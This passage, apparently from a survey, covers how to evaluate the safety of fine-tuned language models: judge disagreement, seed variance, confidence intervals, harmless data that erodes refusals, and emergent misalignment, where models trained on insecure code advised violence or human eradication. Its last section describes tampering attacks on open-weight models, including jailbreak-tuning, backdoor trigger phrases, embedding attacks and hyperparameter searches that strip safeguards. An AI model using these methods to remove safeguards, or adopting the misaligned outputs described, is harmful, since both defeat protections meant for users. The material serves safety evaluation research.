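Evaluators must also decide how to treat incoherent answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes them, whereas *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps them in the total and counts them as not misaligned. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are incoherent and 10 are coherent and harmful, its harmfulness rate is 25% under the first rule and 10% under the second. The 10% figure measures how often a user would get harmful help, and the 25% figure measures how often the model's coherent answers are harmful. Readers can work out both if evaluators report the incoherent answers separately.

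Neither figure measures how the model would respond to a harmful request in the format it was trained on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety prompts to match the task, for example as multiple-choice questions, which would also be closer to how the deployed model is used.

### Judges and benchmarks that disagree

Judges can also disagree about coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also scored the models trained on Alpaca, whose target answers are ordinary prose, with the classifier that comes with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. This classifier checks only whether an answer complies. It generally gave higher rates than Llama Guard, since a model can respond to an unsafe request without saying anything harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two judges often disagreed even about the direction of change between the first and fifth epochs, with Llama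 Guard's harmfulness rate falling while the classifier's compliance rate rose.

The choice of benchmark had a similar effect. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harmfulness rate than the original model on SORRY-Bench prompts but a higher one on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails, with Llama Guard as the judge for both. A paper using only one of these sets could have reported that maths training made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which set it used.

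The same judge model can give very different results depending on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and used each to score the same answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmfulness rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Three prompts that differed only in surface wording gave rates of 13.3%, 15.3% and 33.3%. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 percentage points. The disagreement was also concentrated in certain subjects, with the rate moving by 39.6 points for copyright requests and 4.3 for chemical and biological ones. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording was most accurate, but it does show that two harmfulness rates are hard to compare unless the judge's prompt was the same.

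*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's small trained judge had scored above 0.5. People considered only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, harmful. Four other judges labelled a balanced selection of these answers, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding a second judge can't replace having people read the answers.

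The sample behind these figures left out every answer that the first judge had passed as safe, including the easy refusals, so the figures don't show that safety judges are useless in general. The attacks were also prompt attacks rather than fine-tuning, and one of them could try a request up to 10,000 times. With that many tries, even a judge that is rarely wrong will call some harmless answer harmful. This probably explains why StrongREJECT did so badly here even though it closely matched human ratings on average in its creators' own study. In fine-tuning studies too, an evaluator who searches for the highest score will also select for the judge's mistakes.

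### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If the true harmfulness rate is *θ*, the judge will on average report

reported rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people label a sample of answers, estimating both numbers from it, and solving for *θ*:

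*θ* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, annotators labelled 320 answers without knowing which experimental condition each came from. Against their labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989. If that judge reported that 10% of answers were harmful, the corrected rate would be 10.6%. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate would be (0.10 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0, so all ten answers flagged as harmful in every hundred could be false alarms. False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, as it usually is for a model before fine-tuning.

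The correction can also give the wrong result when comparing two models if the judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong. On the biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 1.38 for Qwen 2.5's, where 1 means no better than guessing. Applying one model's correction to both could place the worse model ahead with apparent confidence. A fine-tuned model may write very differently from the original, so the human-labelled sample should contain answers from both.

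### Training the same model again

Fine-tuning is partly random because a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of LoRA's matrix *A*. The model's answers are also partly random unless the evaluator sets the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token) to zero.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized versions of Alpaca and Dolly, with five seeds for each combination, and tested the models on SORRY-Bench after every epoch. Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied considerably. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly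 with one seed and 82% with another.

They also changed other parts of the setup:

- Repeating the test on the very same model at a temperature of 0.7 gave different results each time, generally with a wider spread for fine-tuned models than for untouched ones. One model scolded the user for a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another.
- Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one Llama model could have found the opposite.
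- Training for more epochs either increased harmfulness or left it at the same raised level.
- Replacing the human-written answers in the training data with answers that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself led to much less harm, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from unfamiliar data and not from the mechanics of training.

The finding on epochs conflicts with the 2026 study, in which harmfulness generally rose at first and then fell. Both papers come from the same Canadian research group, but they used different training settings and main judges. The difference in judges may well explain part of the conflict, since Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench classifier, which also showed rising compliance for Llama-3.2-1B in the 2026 study.

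Other work suggests that this instability is widespread. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models that had not been fine-tuned further, using 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Larger models also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three LoRA runs on a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, a larger difference than any change to the data or training method produced in the study. This figure is for accuracy and doesn't carry over to safety, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences between single runs.

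Small test sets make the problem worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested one defence twice with identical settings, and the refusal rate after an attack was 20% the first time and 40% the second. Each rate came from ten answers, so the runs differed by only two refusals. Even the gap between this defence's 20% and a rival's 50% could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

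### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 10 harmful answers to 100 prompts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. The textbook 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which runs from 4.1% to 15.9%. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations with 100 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that the textbook interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when no answer is harmful, even though 100 refusals don't prove that the model would never comply.

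One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers runs from 5.5% to 17.4% when 10 of 100 answers are harmful, and from 0% to 3.7% when none are.

The formula treats the prompts as independent draws from a larger pool of similar prompts. But benchmarks often contain groups of related prompts, and a model may refuse all of a group or answer all of it, so these prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

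Nothing in the formula refers to training. The interval of 6% to 17% describes one finished model, and training again with another seed gives a different model with its own true rate. If these true rates have a variance of *τ*² between runs, the ASR from a single run has a variance of about

*τ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Estimating *τ*² requires more than one run. In Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, the Wilson intervals for 440 prompts would not overlap, at about 69% to 77% for one seed and 78% to 85% for the other.

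Imagine that the evaluator trains the model four more times and tests each version on the same 100 prompts:

| Training seed (invented data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers out of 100 | 10 | 4 | 25 | 12 | 19 |

The mean is 14% and the standard deviation is 8.2 percentage points. If all five models had the same true rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so most of the spread comes from training. Treating each run as one observation gives an interval of 14 ± 2.78 × 8.2/√5, or about 4% to 24%, where 2.78 is the multiplier for five observations. Pooling the answers as 70 harmful ones out of 500 would wrongly narrow the interval to 11% to 17%, which excludes four of the five results.

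This wider interval is for the average over training runs, but only on these 100 prompts. A report should therefore give both kinds of uncertainty, for example: "Mean ASR over five training seeds was 14% (range 4% to 25%, 95% interval for the mean 4% to 24%). All runs used the same 100 prompts. The first run had an ASR of 10% (Wilson interval 6% to 17%)." Ideally, the report would also list the result for every seed.

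The main result reported should be the mean for accidental damage and the maximum, 25%, for a malicious threat. The highest of five scores is partly due to luck, so the evaluator should test that model again on new prompts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that trying different random seeds was enough to break two published defences.

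### Checks to look for

A reader should first check whether a study used several training seeds. Five is a reasonable number for small models and need not cost much. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly. A result that always uses the same seed is repeatable but may not be typical. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found that none was consistently better than the others.

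Human reviewers should check a sample of the judge's verdicts without knowing which model wrote each answer. The sample must include answers the judge passed as safe, or it cannot reveal harmful answers that the judge missed. It may also need to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that reports a rate of 30%, about 200 human labels are needed to narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited test prompts.

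A good report includes the share of incoherent answers before and after training, the method used to count them, and a few typical answers. These details matter most when the training data has very short or rigid outputs. The report should also include results on at least two benchmarks and the exact judge prompt. If two benchmarks give conflicting results on whether fine-tuning made the model safer, averaging them hides the most important finding.

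Finally, evaluations should test whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. Their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original, which could mean that they had better judgement or that they refused more requests of every kind. XSTest, a benchmark for this problem, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, so their harmfulness rates cannot show whether a version that looked safer also refused more harmless requests.

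## Testing training data that contain no harmful requests

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support messages or exam questions can weaken the model's safety training by accident. Qi and colleagues found this effect in 2023 with general datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Later studies show that the damage depends heavily on the data. Some harmless datasets leave a model's refusals intact, while a few carefully chosen harmless examples can do as much damage as openly harmful ones.

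### Finding the risky examples in a harmless dataset

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that most damage a model's safety during fine-tuning. They filtered out entries with malicious prompts and entries that taught refusals, then ranked the rest by similarity to a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers.

One of their methods compares the model's internal activations at the last token of each example. The other compares gradients. An example's gradient, *g*, lists how the loss on that example (the sum of −log *p* that training minimises) would change with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. After one step on a harmless example *z*, the loss on a harmful example *z*′ falls by approximately

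*η* × *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′)

where *η* is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the product is positive, training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely.

This similarity alone did not rank the examples properly. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 46.6% after training on the 100 Alpaca examples at the top of the list and 53.1% after training on the 100 at the bottom. He and colleagues therefore also measured how similar each example was to safe answers to the same harmful requests, and subtracted that:

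score(*z*) = *g*(*z*) · *g*_harm − *g*(*z*) · *g*_safe

Here *g*_harm is the average gradient for the compliant answers and *g*_safe is the average for the safe ones. Fine-tuning on the top 100 examples by this score gave an ASR of 66.5%, compared with 3.8% for the bottom 100.

The table shows the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 520 harmful requests, averaged over five training runs. An answer counts as a success only if GPT-3.5 gave it the worst of five grades. The original model's ASR was 0%.

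| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples selected by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples selected by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset (different training settings) | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples were about as damaging.

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. When the harmful reference examples were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca prompts asked for a list. When they were hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit conversions. He and colleagues then tested these formats directly. Training on 100 random list examples gave an ASR of 39.4%, and training on 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%. They also took random examples and rewrote only the answers as lists, which raised the ASR from 13.0% to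 55.5%, so the form of the answers must have caused most of the rise. He and colleagues suggest that such training makes the model open its answer with a first step instead of an apology, which fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

An organisation could use the ranking to screen its data before training. On GSM8K's school maths problems, training on 100 random examples gave an ASR of 41.0% and training on the 100 lowest-ranked ones gave 19.4%, with little difference in maths accuracy (21.0% and 19.2%). But the results had a standard deviation of 16 to 18 percentage points between runs, so five runs of each are not enough to rule out chance. The activation method ranked the GSM8K examples in the wrong order, with an ASR of 18.3% for its top 100 and 47.3% for its bottom 100.

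The ranking also depends partly on the model. Compared with random examples, those selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations raised the ASR from 25.9% to 57.0% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 34.2% to 49.3% for Gemma-7B. Screening can show which data to look at first, but the trained model still has to be tested.

Other researchers have looked for further warning signs. *Accidental Misalignment* (Habibe and Jin, 2025) links structural and linguistic patterns in harmless datasets to greater vulnerability. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies how closely the fine-tuning data resemble the model's original safety-training data. Outside users can seldom check this similarity because developers rarely publish their safety-training data.

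### Task data and prompt format

Instead of general instructions like those in Alpaca and Dolly, many users train on questions with a known right answer. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven such datasets, including GSM8K, true-or-false questions and sentence completion, and varied the format in which the same material reached the model. The ordinary format was the one that people usually recommend for the dataset. The other three imitated a malicious user:

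- a format that casts the model in an obedient role, as in the 2023 experiments
- a format that turns each item into an instruction with a full written answer
- a combination of both

With the ordinary format, the ASR stayed at 0% on one set of harmful requests and fell below the original model's 19% on another. For six of the seven datasets, the most harmful malicious format raised the ASR by at least 25 percentage points on the first set of requests and by more than 50 on the second. Automated content filters flagged very little of the reformatted data.

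Eiras and colleagues concluded that ordinary users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when they train on task data. That seems to conflict with the 41.0% that He and colleagues measured after training the same model on GSM8K and testing it on harmful requests from the same source, but the two teams trained the model differently. Eiras and colleagues used all 7,473 problems, and accuracy rose from about 19% to 30%. He and colleagues trained repeatedly on 100 problems, and accuracy rose by less than three points. Few users would keep a model that had learned so little, so the 0% that Eiras and colleagues found is probably closer to what a careful user would see. The teams also used different judges, which may account for part of the gap.

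Eiras and colleagues also tested mixing safety examples into the user's data, a remedy that providers could use. Ordinary safety examples helped only partly, so they had another language model rewrite the examples in the format and style of the user's data. The table shows the ASR of GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. For the last two columns, the researchers mixed in safety examples at a rate of 10%.

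| Format of the task data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Rewritten safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedient role | 56.0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Instruction and written answer | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 28.3% | 12.1% | 0% |

When rewritten safety examples made up just 1% of the data, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell below 5% in most cases. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, although GPT-3.5 lost about seven points with the instruction format. The rewritten examples also led Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse more harmless requests than ordinary safety examples did. A provider would have to repeat the rewriting for every customer, and Eiras and colleagues warn that an attacker could design data to interfere with the rewriting.

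Recent results on ordinary task data are less reassuring than those from 2024. In *SafeGene* (2026), models from five families reached an average accuracy of 90% on four tasks after fine-tuning, while their average ASR rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. In *SafeTune* (2026), 15 of 16 models refused less often across seven benchmarks after one pass of fine-tuning on harmless data from various fields, and the largest drop was 64.5 percentage points.

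Customer-service data may be especially risky. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking service, and the average share of strong refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information, so removing names and contact details before training may protect safety as well as privacy. These messages are open-ended conversation, unlike the multiple-choice and maths questions that Eiras and colleagues used, so knowing that a dataset is "task-specific" is not enough to predict whether it is safe.

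### Medical and legal models

Organisations often start from a model that somebody else has already adapted to their field. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models on both general and field-specific safety benchmarks. Some were widely used medical and legal models, and others were open models that the researchers adapted under controlled conditions and compared with the originals. Fine-tuning on harmless data produced large changes in benchmark results, and models often improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others.

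The benchmarks can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. A medical model might learn to refuse requests for illegal drugs and also become more likely to give unsafe dosing advice. Averaging the two results would make it seem that little had changed. Khan and colleagues object to the common practice of assessing only the base model, since its results may not hold for models built from it.

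Comparisons of individual medical models show the same mixture. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical ethics through conversations in Japanese, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 5.60 and its medical version 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85, a larger drop, so size alone did not protect the model. Both medical versions and a third medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, scored below 4.0 by the third turn of the conversation, which a test with single questions could not have shown.

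Fine-tuning can also cause damage that doesn't involve refusals. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on programming examples made a model better at Python but increased its bias on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes. Training on medical exam questions improved medical accuracy but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These changes may matter more to a hospital or an employer than whether the model answers requests for bomb-making instructions.

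### Training language and test language

Most of the studies so far used English. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless training examples with the help of a language model, checked them for anything related to safety, and translated them into eight languages: Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each version, using three random seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. Native speakers reviewed the translated test requests. The study covered 357 models, including the six originals and repeats with other training settings.

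The table gives some of the compliance rates for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Training language | English test, before → after | Test in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
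| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After training in Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often with harmful requests in English and less often in Hindi. A tester who used only one of these languages would have seen only one of the changes. The results for Gemma-3-4B are more worrying. Training it in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English, and training it in other languages generally made it comply with them less often. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had.

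After fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests but also with fewer harmless ones, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was simply deteriorating. In the other models, changes in safety were not consistently related to changes in general ability, as measured by a short version of the MMLU knowledge test. Measuring changes in the models' internal activations would not have replaced the safety tests. In five of the six models, training in English moved the activations furthest from those of the original model, but the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate.

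The main experiment used fairly strong training settings. With gentler ones, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English still rose from 30.2% to between 36.8% and 44.8%, so the effect does not depend on the strong settings, though they made it larger. Translation is also a source of error. Reviewers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The researchers also had to translate answers back into English for an automatic judge to score, though they argue that this step seldom changes whether an answer counts as compliant. Their main results cover only small models, and the effects were milder at 3 to 4 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

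### Emergent misalignment

A dataset can lack harmful requests and still contain bad answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary coding requests paired with insecure code. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes advised violence or called for the eradication of humans. They named this effect emergent misalignment. They also trained two kinds of control model, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither showed the same effect. Because the educational control was also trained on insecure code, the effect apparently depended on giving such code to someone who had not asked for it.

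The measured rate of misalignment can depend heavily on which questions are asked. Betley and colleagues' best-known rate, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how widely the behaviour spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect varied across questions, and they could partly predict a question's score from the original model's activations on it.

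Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete and had a judge model score each completion from 0 to 10, with lower scores indicating more misalignment. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became more misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both training seeds. These were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the biggest chat models from the two largest model families in the study. Three more became more misaligned with one seed, and the other seven with neither. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score was 3.06 points lower than its control's with one seed and 4.42 points lower with the other.

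Smaller models can still show the effect, because it also depends on the type of data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists other replications, including some with models trained to exploit flaws in the way their work is scored. It also notes the objection that experiments of this kind may not represent normal practice, because real training sets rarely consist entirely of one narrow kind of data. A company whose coding data include some insecure examples among many good ones should expect a weaker effect than these studies report, but how much weaker would have to be measured.

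Training time also appears to affect misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and found that it learned most of the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible, since stopping early normally leaves the loss higher. Under adversarial prompts, however, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

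### Why a refusal test can miss it

Refusal tests consist of harmful requests, but emergent misalignment can appear when the user asks for nothing harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. The prompt contained no harmful request, so a model could refuse every item in SORRY-Bench and still write the violent completion.

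A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which kinds of harmful behaviour a model has. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark with 3,202 test items on eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements presented as fact, and flattery of the user's opinions. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with almost the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions could differ widely across these behaviours. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

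Two features of EMERGE are useful even to testers who don't adopt it. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, which separates the effect of bad answers from that of fine-tuning in general. These control models showed almost no increase in misalignment. The researchers also removed test items that came from the same field as the training data. If a model trained on insecure code writes more malware, it may only be repeating what it learned, and counting that as emergent misalignment would exaggerate how far the behaviour had spread. An organisation should still measure the malware, but report it separately.

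The benchmark also treats refusals differently depending on the behaviour it measures. The researchers count refusals in the total when testing for dangerous content, where refusing is a good result, but exclude them when testing for false statements, because a refusal contains nothing to check. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 factual questions and gets 10 of the other 50 wrong. Its error rate is 20% under this rule, but would be 10% if the refusals were counted.

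### A test procedure for an organisation

The organisation should test the version it intends to deploy, usually the one that performs best at the task, and compare it with the exact model it fine-tuned, tested under the same conditions. It should not use a published safety score for the base model instead. If it started from a medical or legal model that someone else had adapted, it should also test the original general model, or it will miss any safety lost in the earlier adaptation.

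Before training, someone should read a sample of the data. Data containing lists, maths or personal information need closer testing, and any bad advice or insecure code should be corrected. If an organisation suspects that many answers are flawed but cannot remove them all, it can train a control model on the same prompts with checked answers, as the EMERGE researchers did.

The language tests should cover English, the training language and any other language that many users will write in. Each language needs its own baseline. Gemma-3-1B's original compliance rate was 30.2% in English and 17.7% in Portuguese, so comparing a Portuguese result with the English baseline would understate the increase in compliance. Native speakers should check translated requests. Evaluators should also send some requests as plain questions and some in the format of the training data. If the product is a chatbot,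 they should include multi-turn conversations.

No single benchmark covers the types of harm in these studies. A reasonable minimum is:

| Test | Sign of damage |
|---|---|
| General harmful requests, such as SORRY-Bench | The model complies more often |
| Harmful requests from the organisation's own field | The model complies more often |
| Questions about facts and stereotypes | More false or biased answers |
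| Open questions with nothing to refuse | Hostile, deceptive or dangerous answers |
| Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as those in XSTest | The model refuses more often |

The evaluator should keep each result separate, because an improvement in one row doesn't make up for damage in another. Both versions answer the same requests, so the evaluator can look at those on which the verdict changed. Suppose the verdict changed from refusal to compliance on 18 of 440 requests and the other way on 6. The compliance rate rose by only 2.7 percentage points, but if changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among 24 changes would occur only about 2% of the time. The evaluator should read all 24 pairs of answers, which takes a few minutes and will also reveal mistakes by the judge.

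An organisation that trains once and deploys the result only needs to know about that one model, so it can test more requests instead of more seeds. One that retrains every month needs to test several seeds to learn how much its training process varies. In both cases, *SafeTune* recommends measuring every deployed model instead of inferring its safety from the type of training data. That means repeating the tests after each new training run, even on the same data, and after a change of base model. The organisation should also repeat them when it changes the system prompt, adds a language or gives the model a new job, because the earlier results no longer describe how people use the model, even if its weights are the same.

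## Testing deliberate attacks on open-weight models

Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can try many attacks in private and keep the best result. TamperBench imitates that search with its constrained worst case, and its results show how effective such a search can be.

### Nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were base and post-trained versions of eight Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. The other five were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which researchers had added defences.

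Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Three of these six are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which makes a model especially responsive to a particular kind of safety-evading prompt. The table shows each attack's average StrongREJECT score over the 21 models, using each model's most harmful run within the utility limit.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Average score |
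|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Adds wording that sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse | 0.84 |
| Harmful full fine-tuning | Updates every weight | 0.82 |
| Harmful LoRA fine-tuning | Trains only small added matrices | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Teaches the model to link a trigger phrase with compliance | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Translates the harmful data into a language other than English | 0.76 |
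| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Adds wording about the manner of the answer | 0.76 |

Two more attacks imitate accidental damage by training on harmless passages from books, one with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. The ninth, an embedding attack, adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model until the model complies, without changing the weights.

Earlier work on jailbreak-tuning mixed a small share of harmful examples into harmless data, as an attacker might on a closed service. Hossain and colleagues used only harmful data in their three versions, because someone who has the weights doesn't need to hide harmful examples from a provider.

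### Searching for the strongest settings

Fine-tuning a model requires choosing settings such as the length of training and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. If the learning rate is too low, the model still refuses harmful requests after training, and if it is too high, the model may lose the ability to write a sensible answer. The useful range differs between models, so a test with one fixed setting partly measures how well that setting suits the model. Such a test can make a vulnerable model look resistant or rank two models in the wrong order. An early example was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which in 2023 looked fairly robust after a short training run but not after a longer one.

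Suppose that a share *q* of all possible settings removes the safeguards and leaves the model useful. By the same reasoning as for repeated answers to one request, an evaluator who picks *n* settings at random will find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Share of settings that work | 1 run | 10 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 87% |
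| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

If one in ten settings exposes a weakness, a single run would usually miss it. Forty runs would probably find it, but could easily miss a weakness that fewer settings expose.

Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, 6,720 in all. A search program used the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings instead of choosing them at random, which normally finds strong settings sooner than the formula suggests. In a separate experiment with 70 trials per attack, they let the program choose the optimiser too, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. This did not make the attack stronger, so evaluators can probably keep the same optimiser throughout and use their trials to test other settings.

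The researchers tested the embedding attack with a single published configuration, rather than the 40 trials they gave the other attacks, because one run required seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. The attack raised harmfulness comparatively little in the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It may really be weaker, but the small increase could also be due to the researchers trying only one configuration.

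The search also probably made the published worst cases a little too low, because it looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score and the researchers applied the utility limit afterwards. Some of the 40 trials may have gone into refining settings that ruined the model. A search that accounted for lost ability from the start might have found models within the limit that were more harmful.

Testing other attacks is still necessary after a thorough sweep of one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* compared several fine-tuning configurations on the same models and found that success varied considerably between configurations.

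### Every model failed

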